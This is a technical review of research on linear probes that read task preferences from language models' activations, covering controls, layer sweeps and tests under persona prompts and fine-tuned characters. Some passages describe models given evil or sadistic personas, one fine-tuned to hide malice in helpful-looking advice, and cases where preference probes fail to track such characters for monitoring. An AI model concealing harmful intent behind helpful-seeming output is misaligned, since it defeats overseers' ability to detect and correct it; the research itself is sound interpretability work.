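The second number gets a large weight, even though its average is the same for liked and disliked tasks, because it is almost a pure measure of length. Subtracting it removes most of the effect of length from the first number. Consider a short task that the model likes, with the state (−0.2, −0.8). Its first number is negative, so the difference in means would classify it as disliked. The classifier computes $5.26 \times (-0.2) - 4.74 \times (-0.8) \approx 2.7$, which is positive, so it correctly classifies the task as liked.

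The table gives the direction each method would find, scaled to length one, and how often that direction would classify tasks correctly if the classes were equally common. The ridge row assumes labels of 0 and 1 and a penalty equal to the number of examples.

| Method | Direction | Cosine to the difference in means | Tasks sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 1 | 69% |
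| Ridge regression | (0.91, −0.41) | 0.91 | 79% |
| Logistic regression | (0.74, −0.67) | 0.74 | 87% |
| First principal component | (0.75, 0.66) | 0.75 | 61% |

With no penalty, ridge regression would give the same direction as the classifier. As the penalty grows, the ridge direction turns towards the difference in means. The first principal component mostly tracks length. It and the classifier's direction are at about the same angle to the difference in means but on opposite sides of it, so they are nearly at right angles to each other.

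The best direction depends on its use. The classifier's direction is clearly better for sorting new tasks from the same mixture, but (1, 0) is better for changing how much the model likes a task without changing anything else. Adding two units of the classifier's direction changes the state by about (1.49, −1.34), as if the task were much more liked and also shorter. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws the same distinction between the direction in which a state moves when a feature changes and the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The two directions are the same only if no other feature interferes.

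Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression for directions that represent truth. They recommend using the plain difference in means in general, and correcting it by $\Sigma^{-1}$ only when new data resemble the training data. In their experiments, the difference in means generalised about as well as the other probes and influenced the model's outputs more. Gilg and colleagues used only ridge regression, so we don't know how close a difference in means over the same tasks would be to their preference vector.

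The difference in means excludes length here only because the example assumed that the model likes long and short tasks equally. If the tasks it likes were also longer, the difference in means might be (2, 1), which includes length. No formula can fix this by itself, so researchers need controls.

### Controls

A text-encoder baseline estimates how much of the prediction the content of the tasks could explain. It fits the same kind of probe to vectors from a separate encoder. In Gilg's earlier report, a small encoder reached a correlation of 0.35 on topics left out of training, while the probe on Gemma reached 0.82. A small encoder also captures content less well than a model with 27 billion parameters, which may explain part of the gap. Gilg and colleagues therefore switched to a much larger encoder, and the probe on Gemma still beat it. They also acknowledge that the baseline may reflect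 more than descriptive content, because its probe learns from the same utilities and an encoder may represent some of what makes text good or bad. Beating the baseline by a wide margin is good evidence that the model's activations contain information the encoder's vectors lack, but it doesn't show that this information is an evaluation.

Holding out whole topics is a stricter test than holding out tasks. A probe can do well on new mathematics problems by learning only that the model likes mathematics, but this shortcut should fail when mathematics is left out of training. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on 13 of their 14 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. They also removed their direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that direction too, and so on. The new probes predicted preferences for held-out tasks almost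 as well as the original, but predictions for held-out topics collapsed after the first removal. Many directions can therefore predict preferences for held-out tasks by picking up patterns within topics.

The mixture of tasks can also affect the direction. When Gilg and colleagues left out each of the five task sources in turn and refitted everything, the new utilities correlated with the old ones at 0.93 or more. The new directions had cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original, and leaving out Alpaca, the set of general instructions, changed the direction most. Two random directions in 5,376 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.01, so these are recognisably the same direction. But a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so a different pool of tasks could have produced a noticeably different vector.

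Measuring training and test tasks in independent runs keeps their errors from being linked. In a single run, a lucky win for one over the other raises the winner's fitted utility and lowers the loser's. To check the direction itself, *Pretty Linear Liars* suggests testing whether its correlation with the target reappears in a separate sample of prompts, where a chance correlation should vanish.

To test the whole pipeline, researchers shuffle the utilities among tasks at random and rerun every step, including the choice of layer and penalty. With 1,000 test tasks, the correlation should be within a few hundredths of zero. A higher correlation would reveal a mistake, such as choosing the layer by its test score. Researchers could also shuffle utilities only among tasks on the same topic. If a probe trained on those labels predicted the real utilities nearly as well as the original, it would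 have to be relying mainly on topic.

Random directions are an important control when researchers steer a model with the probe's direction, because any large enough change to the model's activations might alter its choices. Gilg and colleagues found that steering with a random direction at the same strength had no effect on which task the model picked. This rules out the size of the change as the explanation for the probe's effect. It is weaker evidence that the probe's direction encodes preference rather than some related property, since a random direction seldom encodes anything in particular. Steering with a direction for task length or topic would be a stricter test.

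### The same arithmetic with somebody else's labels

All these controls test the link between activations and labels, so they can't detect whether the labels measure the wrong thing. For example, *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* introduces PaLRS, a method that applies the difference in means to data that researchers also call preferences.

PaLRS takes 100 pairs of chosen and rejected answers, discards the questions, runs each answer through the model by itself, and subtracts the averages:

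$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{chosen}} - \bar{x}_{\text{rejected}} .$$

It finds candidate directions this way at each template token that follows the text, and at layers from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. It keeps the candidate with the largest positive dot product with the average activation for chosen answers. It then rescales this direction to the length of that average and adds a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model writes.

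The method improved performance in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores rose by about 14% on average relative to the unsteered models, and the largest Llama model went from 72% to 82% correct. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a direction from coding answers raised scores by about 22% on average. These figures come from the best steering strength for each model, and steering too strongly made performance worse.

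This is evidence that the models represent something that separates chosen from rejected answers, and that adding it can change what they write. It isn't evidence about which tasks the models would pick. The study presents the method as a way to align models with human preferences, but the pairs it used favour answers with correct mathematics or better code. The direction may well encode something like "correct working", which would explain the higher scores.

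The procedure never uses the model's own choices. If the labels came from annotators who dislike poetry, the same subtraction would produce a direction that separates prose from verse in any model that represents the difference, even one that always picks poetry.

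## What probes can read, and where

Linear probes trained on a model's own choices predict its choices well, even on topics absent from their training data. But a probe might do this by learning which kinds of task the model picks, so the accuracy figures are hard to interpret without their controls.

### Probes on hypothetical outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues measured models' utilities and trained probes in the same study. They passed one outcome at a time through a model, such as a sentence about receiving a kayak, and recorded the hidden state $x$. A linear function, $\mu = w \cdot x + b$, gave the mean of the outcome's utility, and a second probe gave the variance. They put both into the Thurstonian formula and trained the weights on the model's recorded choices between outcomes. Gilg and colleagues later split this into two steps, first fitting utilities to the choices and then fitting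 a probe to the utilities.

Mazeika and colleagues compared their probes with their ordinary fit, which estimates a separate utility for each outcome and uses nothing from inside the network. The probes' accuracy on test choices rose with layer depth and model size, and in larger models it approached that of the ordinary fit. They conclude that the hidden states of large models contain representations of utility, and compare this to findings in other species.

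The comparison with the free fit is more informative than the rise in accuracy. Small models choose less consistently, so any set of utilities predicts their choices badly, and a probe could do poorly on a small model even if the model represented utilities well. But with only 500 outcomes and thousands of weights, a linear probe can assign almost any utility to each outcome it trains on, so matching the free fit is informative only on outcomes that appear in none of the training pairs.

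*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) shows how much this kind of overlap can matter. It tests whether a probe can predict from a model's hidden states which of two replies a person preferred. In an earlier version, the probes were tested on data derived from their own training pairs. A probe that scored each reply separately was right only 21.75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and the paper took this as a sign that the model encodes preference as a comparison between replies. The current version keeps the training and test pairs separate, and a linear probe picks the preferred reply in about 61% of held-out pairs. The paper also withdraws the conclusion about comparisons, because linear probes can't distinguish a comparison from two separate scores. Since $w \cdot (x_A - x_B)$ equals $w \cdot x_A - w \cdot x_B$, a linear score for a comparison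 is always the difference between the replies' separate scores.

Gilg and colleagues describe their study as the first to extract value representations directly from revealed preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes on a model's picks between pairs in *Utility Engineering*, so the claim is too strong if any such pick counts as a revealed preference. It seems fair in a narrower sense, because *Utility Engineering* measured mainly stated preferences, whereas Gilg and colleagues had Gemma carry out the task it picked. Probes were also a small part of *Utility Engineering*, which used them to predict choices but not to steer the model.

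### New tasks and new topics

Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B whose predictions correlated at 0.867 with the utilities of tasks it had not seen. On Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open model from Alibaba, the correlation was 0.943. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* had already reported 0.86 on Gemma and 0.915 on GPT-OSS-120B, so the method works on models from three different developers.

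Correlations are easier to interpret as a rate of correct orderings. If the predictions and the utilities together follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$, the probability that a probe puts two random tasks in the same order as their utilities is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The table applies this formula to the main results. "New topics" means that the probe trained without any tasks on the topic in question.

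| Model | New tasks | Pairs in the right order | New topics | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 83% | 0.834 | 81% |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 89% | 0.872 | 84% |

These percentages are approximate, since real utilities aren't exactly normal. They also refer to the order of the fitted utilities rather than to individual picks, which are noisier and harder to predict. That is why the earlier probe on Gemma got 77% of picks right.

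Noise in the utilities explains only part of what the Gemma probe misses. A correlation of 0.867 means that the probe accounts for about 75% of the variance in utility, while the repeat runs in the earlier report suggested that a perfect readout could account for about 94%. More data of the same kind would probably not close the gap, because the earlier probe, trained on 10,000 tasks, and the later one, trained on 4,000, had nearly the same accuracy. The missing part might be in a form a linear probe can't read, or at other tokens. The model might also compute it only when given two tasks to compare.

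The results on new topics matter more than those on new tasks. Suppose that differences between topics accounted for 60% of the variance in utility, and differences between tasks on the same topic accounted for the rest. A probe that detected only the topic would then correlate at $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ with the utilities of new tasks on familiar topics, but it would fail on new topics. The probes performed only slightly worse on new topics, so they must detect more than which topics the model picks most. Qwen's probe lost more accuracy than Gemma's, which suggests that more of its extra accuracy on familiar topics came from patterns within those topics.

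Gilg and colleagues pooled the predictions for all the left-out topics before computing the correlation. To score well, a probe had to put each new topic at about the right level relative to the others, as well as rank the tasks within it. This is less demanding when harmful requests are left out than when mathematics is, because the remaining topics include security and legal matters and attempts to manipulate a model. A probe could learn from those that the model avoids anything that looks illicit, and apply that to requests about bribery. The test rules out a probe that depends on the label "harmful request", but not one that depends on a broader descriptive property shared by several topics.

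### Where the signal appears

Gilg and colleagues fitted probes at 20 layers of Gemma, from 3% to 95% of the way through the network, to see where probes can read preferences. They probed two tokens at each layer, the one that closes the user's turn and the later role marker that names the model as the next speaker. Accuracy in this sweep was slightly lower than in the main result, so the comparison between layers is more useful than the exact values.

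The correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly through the first half of the network and levelled off from layer 26 to layer 35, with peaks of 0.835 at layer 29 for the role marker and 0.825 at layer 32 for the token that closes the turn. It then declined slowly up to layer 59, the last layer tested.

The probe already reaches a correlation of 0.6 at layer 2, where the network has had little opportunity to do more than gather the words of the request. That corresponds to ordering about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with about 81% at the peak. Words such as "story" and "bribe" probably predict much of what Gemma picks, so any claim about internal evaluation has to rest on what the later layers add.

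Probes at two layers can predict equally well using different directions, so Gilg and colleagues measured the cosine between the probes from every pair of layers. The probes fell into two loose groups, with those from layers 2 to 17 nearly at right angles to the late ones. Probes from layer 29 onwards had cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between neighbouring layers. The direction becomes fairly stable at about layer 26.

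They also trained a probe at one layer and tested it on activations from another. This measures something slightly different, since two probes can have different weights and still give similar predictions. They found the same division between early and late layers. A probe from any layer after about 26 predicted well at any other layer in that range, but probes did much worse when moved between the early and late parts of the network. For example, a probe trained at layer 32 would still work at layer 45 but would be close to useless at layer 10.

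A stable direction makes sense in a network built around a residual stream, because a signal that is complete by the middle of the network can remain readable almost to the end without any later layer maintaining it. For the same reason, reading the signal well at layer 59 is only weak evidence that the model still uses it there.

The best depth for a probe differs between models. On Gemma, the probe did best at layer 32, about halfway through the network. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the best layer was 38, 79% of the way through, and on GPT-OSS-120B it was 18. Anyone monitoring a new model's preferences would have to search for the best layer again.

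The choice of token matters less, as long as the token comes after the request. Gilg and colleagues compared the token that closes the user's turn, the role marker, the last token of the prompt, and an average over the task's tokens. On Gemma, the three turn-boundary tokens gave correlations within 0.01 of one another and essentially the same direction in the middle and late layers, while the average was visibly worse. On Qwen, the role marker and the last token did slightly better than the end of the turn, so the main Qwen results use the last token.

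The average probably does worse because it includes states from before the model has processed the whole request. For example, in "Write a cheerful story that teaches the reader how to bribe an inspector", the states over the first few words can reflect only a request for a cheerful story, which is close to the kind of task Gemma prefers most. The average gives those states as much weight as the ones that come after "bribe".

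### Does the probe read topic or value?

Early layers and held-out topics give only indirect evidence on whether the probe reads what a task is about or how much the model favours it, while comparison with a text encoder gives more direct evidence. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* found that a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, did far worse than Gemma on new topics, and concluded that the meaning of the tasks explained some but not most of the signal.

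A commenter objected that the encoder, with 22 million parameters, was more than a thousand times smaller than Gemma, and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much stronger encoder with 8 billion. Gilg agreed and ran the comparison. The new baseline came close to the probe on Gemma's pre-trained version, and its results on individual topics looked similar. The original baseline had therefore greatly understated how much of the prediction could come from a good description of the task.

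When Gilg and colleagues used the stronger encoder as their baseline, Gemma and Qwen's remaining lead was larger on new topics, as one would expect if the encoder's probe relied more on topic. This is the best evidence from decoding alone that the instruction-tuned models represent something beyond task content, though they might just represent tasks more precisely than the encoder does.

The encoder also did well on material outside the original pool of tasks. Gilg and colleagues applied their probe, which was trained only on tasks, to true and false statements. The average scores of the two groups were about 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen, but the encoder's probe was competitive on the same test. The encoder also did better than Gemma's own preference vector at separating harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic, reading at the end of the user's turn.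 Since a system that never has to choose a task can support these distinctions, they aren't good evidence that the probe has found a general sense of "good" or Gemma's own evaluation.

### What the pre-trained model already contains

A third source of predictions was Gemma before instruction tuning. This model has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so it doesn't have the tuned model's preferences in any ordinary sense. In Gilg's earlier report, a probe on its activations nevertheless predicted the tuned model's utilities with a correlation of 0.63. On new topics, this probe's accuracy fell much more than that of the probe on the tuned model. The tuned model's probe had its largest advantage on harmful requests, security and legal topics, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding, areas that developers concentrate on when they train an assistant.

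*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* offers two explanations. In the first, the pre-trained model learns to represent what any character in a text values, because this helps it predict what the character will do. Instruction tuning then reuses this ability for the Assistant. In the second, the pre-trained model has only descriptive features that correlate with value, just as an animal's representation that an action leads to food need not be a desire for food. Instruction tuning might later turn such features into evaluations. Both explanations predict that a probe on the pre-trained model will do fairly well, so the probe's success doesn't show which is correct.

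The difference between the two versions of Gemma is also hard to interpret. Gilg read the tuned model at a turn-boundary token but the pre-trained model at the last token of the task, because the pre-trained model had never learned the chat template. Part of the gap could come from this choice of token. In reply to a commenter, he proposed averaging over the whole prompt in both models, but acknowledged that even this would not rule out a more mundane explanation. Instruction tuning might concentrate information about a request at the end of the user's turn, which would make every property of the task easier to read there, whether or not the model has preferences.

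The same commenter suggested a better test, which would train four probes on two models, A and B, to predict each model's preferences from its own activations and from the other's. If A represented tasks better than B, its activations should predict both sets of preferences better. If each model had access to its own evaluations, its activations should predict its preferences better than the other model's activations do. The test needs two models with different preferences, because if A and B ranked the tasks identically, predicting one model's preferences would be the same as predicting the other's. Gilg noted that current models have rather similar preferences.

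### Removing the direction and fitting again

To test whether the preference vector is the only direction in Gemma that predicts utilities, Gilg and colleagues repeatedly removed the probe's direction from saved layer 32 activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Because the activations were already saved, this could not affect the model's behaviour.

The later probes could stay almost as accurate on familiar topics because removing a direction deletes only one number out of 5,376, and a new probe can often reconstruct much of what that number contained from others that correlate with it. Some information can survive even in two dimensions. In the example with liked and disliked tasks of different lengths, the logistic classifier sorted 87% of tasks correctly. Removing its direction leaves one number per task, which is still enough to sort 60% correctly. Far more information will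 usually remain in a much larger space.

The collapse on new topics after the first removal reflects a stricter measure than the pooled one. Gilg and colleagues computed a correlation within each of 13 left-out topics and averaged the results, so a probe could not score well just by predicting which topics the model picks more often. It had to rank tasks within a topic that was absent from its training data. The later probes may have relied on specific patterns, such as a preference for comedies over tragedies or for number theory over word problems. A probe could learn these patterns from thousands of examples, but they would not help it rank coding tasks.

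High accuracy on held-out tasks is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found anything general. A researcher who trained only the third or fourth probe in this series and tested it only on familiar topics would have reported nearly the same success.

Gilg and colleagues also tested the first few directions on prompts that had Gemma play other characters. The second direction predicted those characters' preferences almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. It should have done much worse if it contained only quirks of the training topics. They conclude that changes in preference between characters involve at least two dimensions, and they claim only that a direction with the right properties exists, not that it is unique.

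### Prediction without evaluation

In another comment on the earlier report, a reader suggested that the probe might read how likely something is to appear in the model's answer, and that choosing a task might be no different from continuing any other text. Gilg replied that the probe also works on prompts with a single task, so it can't be reading a choice between two.

This deals with the simplest version of the worry, but at the end of the user's turn the model is about to respond, and its state there may well reflect whether it will comply or refuse, or how well it is likely to do. Either could correlate with the utilities across many topics, since Gemma rarely picks the tasks it would refuse. A probe for upcoming compliance might then pass the tests on new tasks and new topics without measuring how much the model favours a task among those it would willingly do.

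A linear probe could even produce an accurate utility for a model that has no internal state for utility at all. Suppose a model represents two properties of each task along separate directions at right angles, $d_1$ for being a story and $d_2$ for being harmful. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 1 when a task has the property and 0 when it doesn't, the state is

$$x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 .$$

Suppose also that the model's choices fit utilities of $2f_1 - 3f_2$, so that a harmless story gets 2 and a harmful one gets −1. A regression on enough tasks will find the weights $w = 2d_1 - 3d_2$, and then

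$$w \cdot x = 2f_1 - 3f_2 .$$

The probe reads the utility perfectly, but it does the addition itself. The model might apply the weights 2 and −3 only when it compares two tasks, and represent no total when it processes one task alone. A probe on the pre-trained version of Gemma could work fairly well in the same way, since the model would only need to represent the properties and the probe would learn the weights from the tuned model's choices.

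Testing on new topics makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because some properties, such as harmfulness, may affect preferences in much the same way across topics. Changing the model's preferences would reveal such a probe. If a prompt made the model dislike stories, $f_1$ and $f_2$ would not change, so the old probe would still give a harmless story a score of 2.

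## Does the reading change when the preference changes?

Researchers test whether a probe measures a preference or only a task's properties by keeping the task fixed, changing what the model prefers, and checking whether the probe's score changes with the model's choices.

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on the ordinary Assistant, with no instructions about what to like, and did not refit it for these tests. Gemma has no separate slot for such instructions, so they put them at the start of the user's message, before the task. Attention can then carry the instructions into the vectors for the task's tokens and for the turn-boundary tokens, where the probe reads.

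### Cheese, maths and TED talks

The simplest prompts state a like or a dislike, such as "you adore cheese". *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* covers eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather. Each subject has one positive prompt, one negative prompt and six tasks written for the experiment. For every task, Gilg measured how much the prompt changed the chance that Gemma picked it and how much the prompt changed the probe's score. The two changes correlated at 0.65 across all tasks and at 0.95 on tasks about the prompt's subject. The later paper found the same pattern on Qwen-3.5-122B.

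The 0.95 correlation is easier to reach than it looks, because it pools prompts that push in opposite directions. Suppose "adore" prompts raise both the choices and the scores by 1 on average, "hate" prompts lower both by 1, and within each group the two vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.23. The pooled correlation is then $1/(1 + 0.23^2) \approx 0.95$, even though the score carries no information about which cheese tasks moved most. A probe could reach 0.95 just by getting the sign right, though a purely descriptive probe couldn't do that.

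In a harder test, Gilg repeated the full set of comparisons under each prompt and fitted new utilities, which correlated at only 0.11 with the Assistant's. The old probe, applied to activations from the new prompts, gave predictions that correlated at 0.63 with the new utilities and got 66% of pairs right. If it had only reproduced the Assistant's ranking, the correlation would have been about 0.11.

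Gilg tested conflicting preferences by putting each of the eight subjects into an unrelated kind of task. For example, a model told that it hates cheese was given a maths problem about cheese, so it had to weigh that dislike against its usual liking for maths. On the targeted tasks, changes in score and changes in choice had a correlation of 0.86. In a two-sided version, one prompt in each pair said that the model loves cheese and finds maths tedious, and the other reversed both preferences. The correlation over 48 such prompts was 0.88.

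Both prompts in a pair mention the same topics and contain one expression of liking and one complaint. A probe that responded only to which words appear would hardly distinguish them, so the state it reads must connect the liking to the right topic. Neither prompt specifies how much a love of cheese should count against boredom with maths, and Gilg and colleagues argue from this that the probe follows how the model itself resolves the conflict. The evidence is a little weaker than the correlation suggests, because some of the targeted tasks may have involved no conflict. A task counted as targeted if it matched either the subject or the type of task.

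In the most fine-grained test, Gilg wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt and varied only the sentence about one interest. For example, a character might be fascinated by TED talks on AI in one version and find them painfully dull in another. He then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. Ranked by the difference in score, the task about the target interest came first in 36 of 40 comparisons and second, behind a similar task, in the other four. By chance, it would rank first in about one of the 40. On Qwen it came first in 26 of 28 comparisons, and both exceptions involved the same maths problem.

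According to Gilg and colleagues, a descriptive probe should not respond to this edit, since nine of the ten sentences and all of the tasks stay the same. That seems too strong, because any good summary of the whole text would include the stated distaste for TED talks and the request about a TED talk that follows it, and a linear probe on such a summary might also give a lower score. All of these prompts state explicitly what the model is supposed to like, so on their own they can't separate the model's evaluation from the wording.

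### The evil persona and the text encoder

Gilg and colleagues tested a persona named Damien Kross, who takes pleasure in suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They took about 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each one as a harmless request on the same topic. Three other models vetted the labels, and the researchers' own labels agreed on 29 of 30 sampled prompts. The researchers then wrote an answer to each request, had Gemma process it as if it were Gemma's own, and read the preference vector at the token that closes the assistant's turn. To see how much the wording could explain, they gave the same conversations to the large text encoder from their earlier comparison, with a probe fitted to the same utilities.

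| | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector, harmful minus harmless | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder, harmful minus harmless | −3.23 | −1.01 |

For the Assistant, the probe scored harmful exchanges well below their harmless partners. Under the evil prompt, it scored the harmful exchanges higher, but the encoder's probe did not. A control persona called Aura, an AI that claims to have experiences, narrowed the gap on Gemma without reversing it, so an unusual persona isn't enough by itself to reverse the scores.

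Gilg and colleagues conclude that descriptive features are not sufficient to produce the flip. But the evil prompt also shrank the encoder's gap by about 69%. If the preference vector had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have ended at about −1.4. Wording could therefore account for much of the movement towards zero, and only the remaining distance, from −1.4 to +1.15, is evidence for something more. The comparison also tests only one encoder. One that described the conversation better might cross zero too, just as replacing the small encoder in the earlier report closed much of the gap on topics.

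The flip also appeared only on Gemma, at the assistant's turn. On Qwen, the gap only narrowed at both the user's and the assistant's turn. On Gemma, it only narrowed at the end of the user's turn, where the researchers trained the probe and where the encoder separates harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector does. The best evidence that the vector follows an inverted preference therefore comes from a token it was not trained on.

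One possible reason is that Gemma doesn't fully take on the role until the conversation includes an evil answer in its own voice. In a separate test with open-ended prompts, it complied with none of the harmful requests under the evil prompt unless the researchers also steered it. At the end of the user's turn, its internal state may therefore still partly reflect an Assistant that is about to refuse. If so, the result would not count against the probe, but the persona's prompt would be a poor guide to what the model prefers at that point.

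The same researchers also applied the probe to true and false statements under personas that lie. They took the statements from CREAK, a dataset of commonsense claims, and kept only those that both models judged correctly all three times. On Gemma, the gap between true and false statements went from about 1.9 standard deviations for the Assistant to −1.84 when the prompt described a compulsive liar. The encoder's probe also flipped when a prompt told the model to lie, so the flip on truth is weak evidence that the model's state contains more than the text does, even though it looks cleaner than the result on harm. But it shows that the encoder's probe can flip, which makes its failure to flip on harm more informative.

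The difference between the models reversed for political statements. On Qwen, the probe's ordering of left-leaning and right-leaning claims switched between the Democrat and Republican prompts. On Gemma, the separation was large under the Democrat prompt and near zero under the Republican one.

### From one persona to another

If a probe trained on the Assistant also predicted other characters' preferences, that would suggest that the model reuses some of the same internal states for all of them. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's preferences under fifteen persona prompts and with no prompt, grouped the preference profiles by similarity, and picked personas from different groups to avoid testing near-copies. The final set had seven members: the Assistant, Aura, a mathematician, a strategist who wants power, a contrarian, a slacker, and the evil persona. The researchers fitted separate utilities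 to each persona's choices over the full pool of 6,000 tasks.

The main baseline is the correlation between two personas' utilities. The Assistant's utilities correlate with the evil persona's at −0.146, so a probe that only predicted what the Assistant would want could reach about that correlation. The probe's predictions from activations under the evil prompt correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.243. The probe also beat the baseline for each of the other five personas. When the researchers trained a probe on each persona and tested it on every other, all 42 combinations beat their baselines, with an average correlation of about 0.44.

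A probe could beat this baseline while still mostly tracking the Assistant's utilities. If its prediction for a task were the Assistant's utility plus 0.4 times the evil persona's, with both on the same scale and no noise, it would correlate with the evil persona's utilities at about 0.25, close to the observed 0.243, and with the Assistant's at 0.92. A correlation of 0.243 corresponds to ordering about 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

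The baseline also does not account for the wording of the prompts, most of which state what the character likes. The slacker's prompt describes someone who welcomes questions with one-sentence answers and dreads multi-step proofs, and the mathematician's describes someone who dismisses creative writing. A text encoder given the same prompts might also beat the correlation between utilities. The transfer is therefore good evidence that the reading depends on the persona, but weaker evidence that it depends on an internal evaluation.

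Probes also carried over the preferences of the persona they were trained on. For the 30 combinations that leave out the Assistant, Gilg and colleagues compared each probe's predictions with three sets of utilities:

| Predictions compared with the utilities of | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| the persona the probe was trained on | 0.674 |
| the persona the model was playing | 0.43 |
| the Assistant | 0.375 |

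A probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the strategist will typically reflect the mathematician's preferences more than the strategist's. The researchers also used these figures to test one popular view, that a single underlying agent plays every persona. If that agent resembled the Assistant, the errors of all the probes should lean towards the Assistant's preferences. They leaned slightly more towards the mathematician's, and about equally towards Aura's and the strategist's.

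Of all the probes, the slacker's was the most accurate on its own persona and the least accurate on the others, while the contrarian's was the reverse. The slacker mostly wants short, easy tasks, so its probe may have learned to detect effort, a descriptive property that predicts the slacker's choices very well but not those of the other personas. The contrarian has no favourite subject, so its probe has fewer such shortcuts to learn. Training on several personas should also remove shortcuts, and with the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on new personas rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

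The vectors of the seven probes were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.09, but this does not necessarily mean that there are seven different representations. In the two-dimensional example of liked and disliked tasks, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero, yet projections on them correlate at 0.9 within each class because length raises both. Gilg and colleagues make the same point about the probes and base their argument on the predictions. The low cosine does mean that the probes did not recover one common direction, so the sharing they report is between the probes' readings.

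A direction that predicts the Assistant's preferences may predict those of some other personas poorly. The researchers removed the preference vector and the second probe's direction, then trained a third probe. It predicted the utilities of personas with positive interests at about 0.50, but those of personas that invert the usual preferences at only about 0.16. This is roughly what one would expect of a probe that reads descriptions, and the preference vector did better.

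The result for the evil persona has not been stable, though. In the earlier report, a probe trained on the Assistant predicted the preferences of a sadist, also called Damien Kross, at −0.16. The same probe reached 0.38 for a more theatrical villain, 0.73 for an aesthete and 0.74 for a Midwestern pragmatist. That round used a different pool of tasks, a neighbouring layer and a different turn-boundary token. Because the evil persona's result moved from −0.16 to +0.243 under such changes, it should carry less weight than the transfer between milder personas, which was positive in both rounds. However, a probe trained on the villain did predict the sadist's preferences, at 0.68.

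### Characters trained into the weights

Developers can also give a model a character by fine-tuning it, which leaves no persona prompt for a probe to react to. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the original Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to eleven versions that other researchers had trained to be, for example, sarcastic, poetic, remorseful or sycophantic. For all eleven, the probe's scores correlated more strongly with the altered model's utilities than the original model's utilities did. One version was trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original's and 0.25 with the probe's scores, almost the same figures as for the evil prompt on Gemma.

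These comparisons used the best of five layers for each character, which favours the probe because the baseline had only one attempt. But one model had a persona in its prompt and the other had a persona in its weights, so their agreement is hard to attribute to the wording of a prompt.

The transfer failed on Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,485 examples, half showing a sadist and half giving harmful medical or financial advice. The fine-tuned model picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs, refused only 4% of the time, and kept nearly all of its general abilities. A probe trained on the sadist scored 0.71 at predicting the sadist's utilities, while the Assistant's probe scored −0.10. The sadist's probe scored +0.05 at predicting the Assistant's utilities.

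Gilg and colleagues call this a clear negative result, and it is one compared with the scores of 0.4 to 0.7 typical of prompted personas. It might look better against the baseline they used elsewhere, the correlation between the persona's utilities and the Assistant's. The sadist ranks topics in roughly the reverse order of the Assistant, so that correlation is probably negative and could be lower than the probe's score of −0.10. Even so, the probe predicts the sadist's preferences too poorly to be useful for monitoring.

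It isn't clear what made the difference. Fine-tuning may install preferences that the model represents in a new way, but it didn't prevent transfer on Llama, where the fine-tuning was different and the model much smaller. The researchers also suggest that a small model has to compress many characters into shared directions, while a large one can keep them apart. Comparing prompted and fine-tuned sadists on the same model, and repeating this at several model sizes, would distinguish these explanations.

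Gilg and colleagues changed their claims as their evidence changed. In the abstract on the page of ICML, a machine learning conference, they say that the preference representation is "largely shared across personas". In the conclusion of their revised paper, they say only that some preference information transfers across prompted personas, and they call the picture "not yet conclusive". The revised wording fits the results much better. The probe leans towards its training persona, orders 58% of the evil persona's pairs correctly and fails on the fine-tuned sadist, so it has found something shared, but not most of the preference representation.

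### Compliance, salience and likelihood

Even if the reading moves with the model's choices, the vector might be tracking something else that the prompts change, such as how well a task complies with the persona prompt. Under "you adore cheese", for example, a cheese task complies and gets a high score. Gilg and colleagues collected several pieces of evidence against this explanation. The probe learned from prompts that contained no persona, the characters on Llama had no persona prompt either, and the prompts that set cheese against maths don't determine which task would comply best. In addition, steering the evil persona towards a harmless task makes it pick that task against its instructions.

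Together, these results make a narrow compliance reading unlikely. A broader version remains possible, in which the vector measures how well a task suits whatever character the model is playing, whether that character comes from a prompt, fine-tuning or the default. But it is hard to say how this suitability would differ from the character's preference in the functional sense used here.

Salience alone, where a probe responds to tasks that match something prominent in the context, is easier to rule out. A prompt about hating cheese makes cheese as prominent as one about adoring it, yet the two moved the scores in opposite directions. The biographies control for salience more tightly, because both versions mention TED talks on AI, so subtracting one score from the other cancels any effect of the mention itself. Gilg and colleagues grant that their evidence doesn't exclude every explanation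 of this type, and a mixture of salience and tone, in which pleasant mentions raise a task's score and unpleasant ones lower it, would still fit the biographies.

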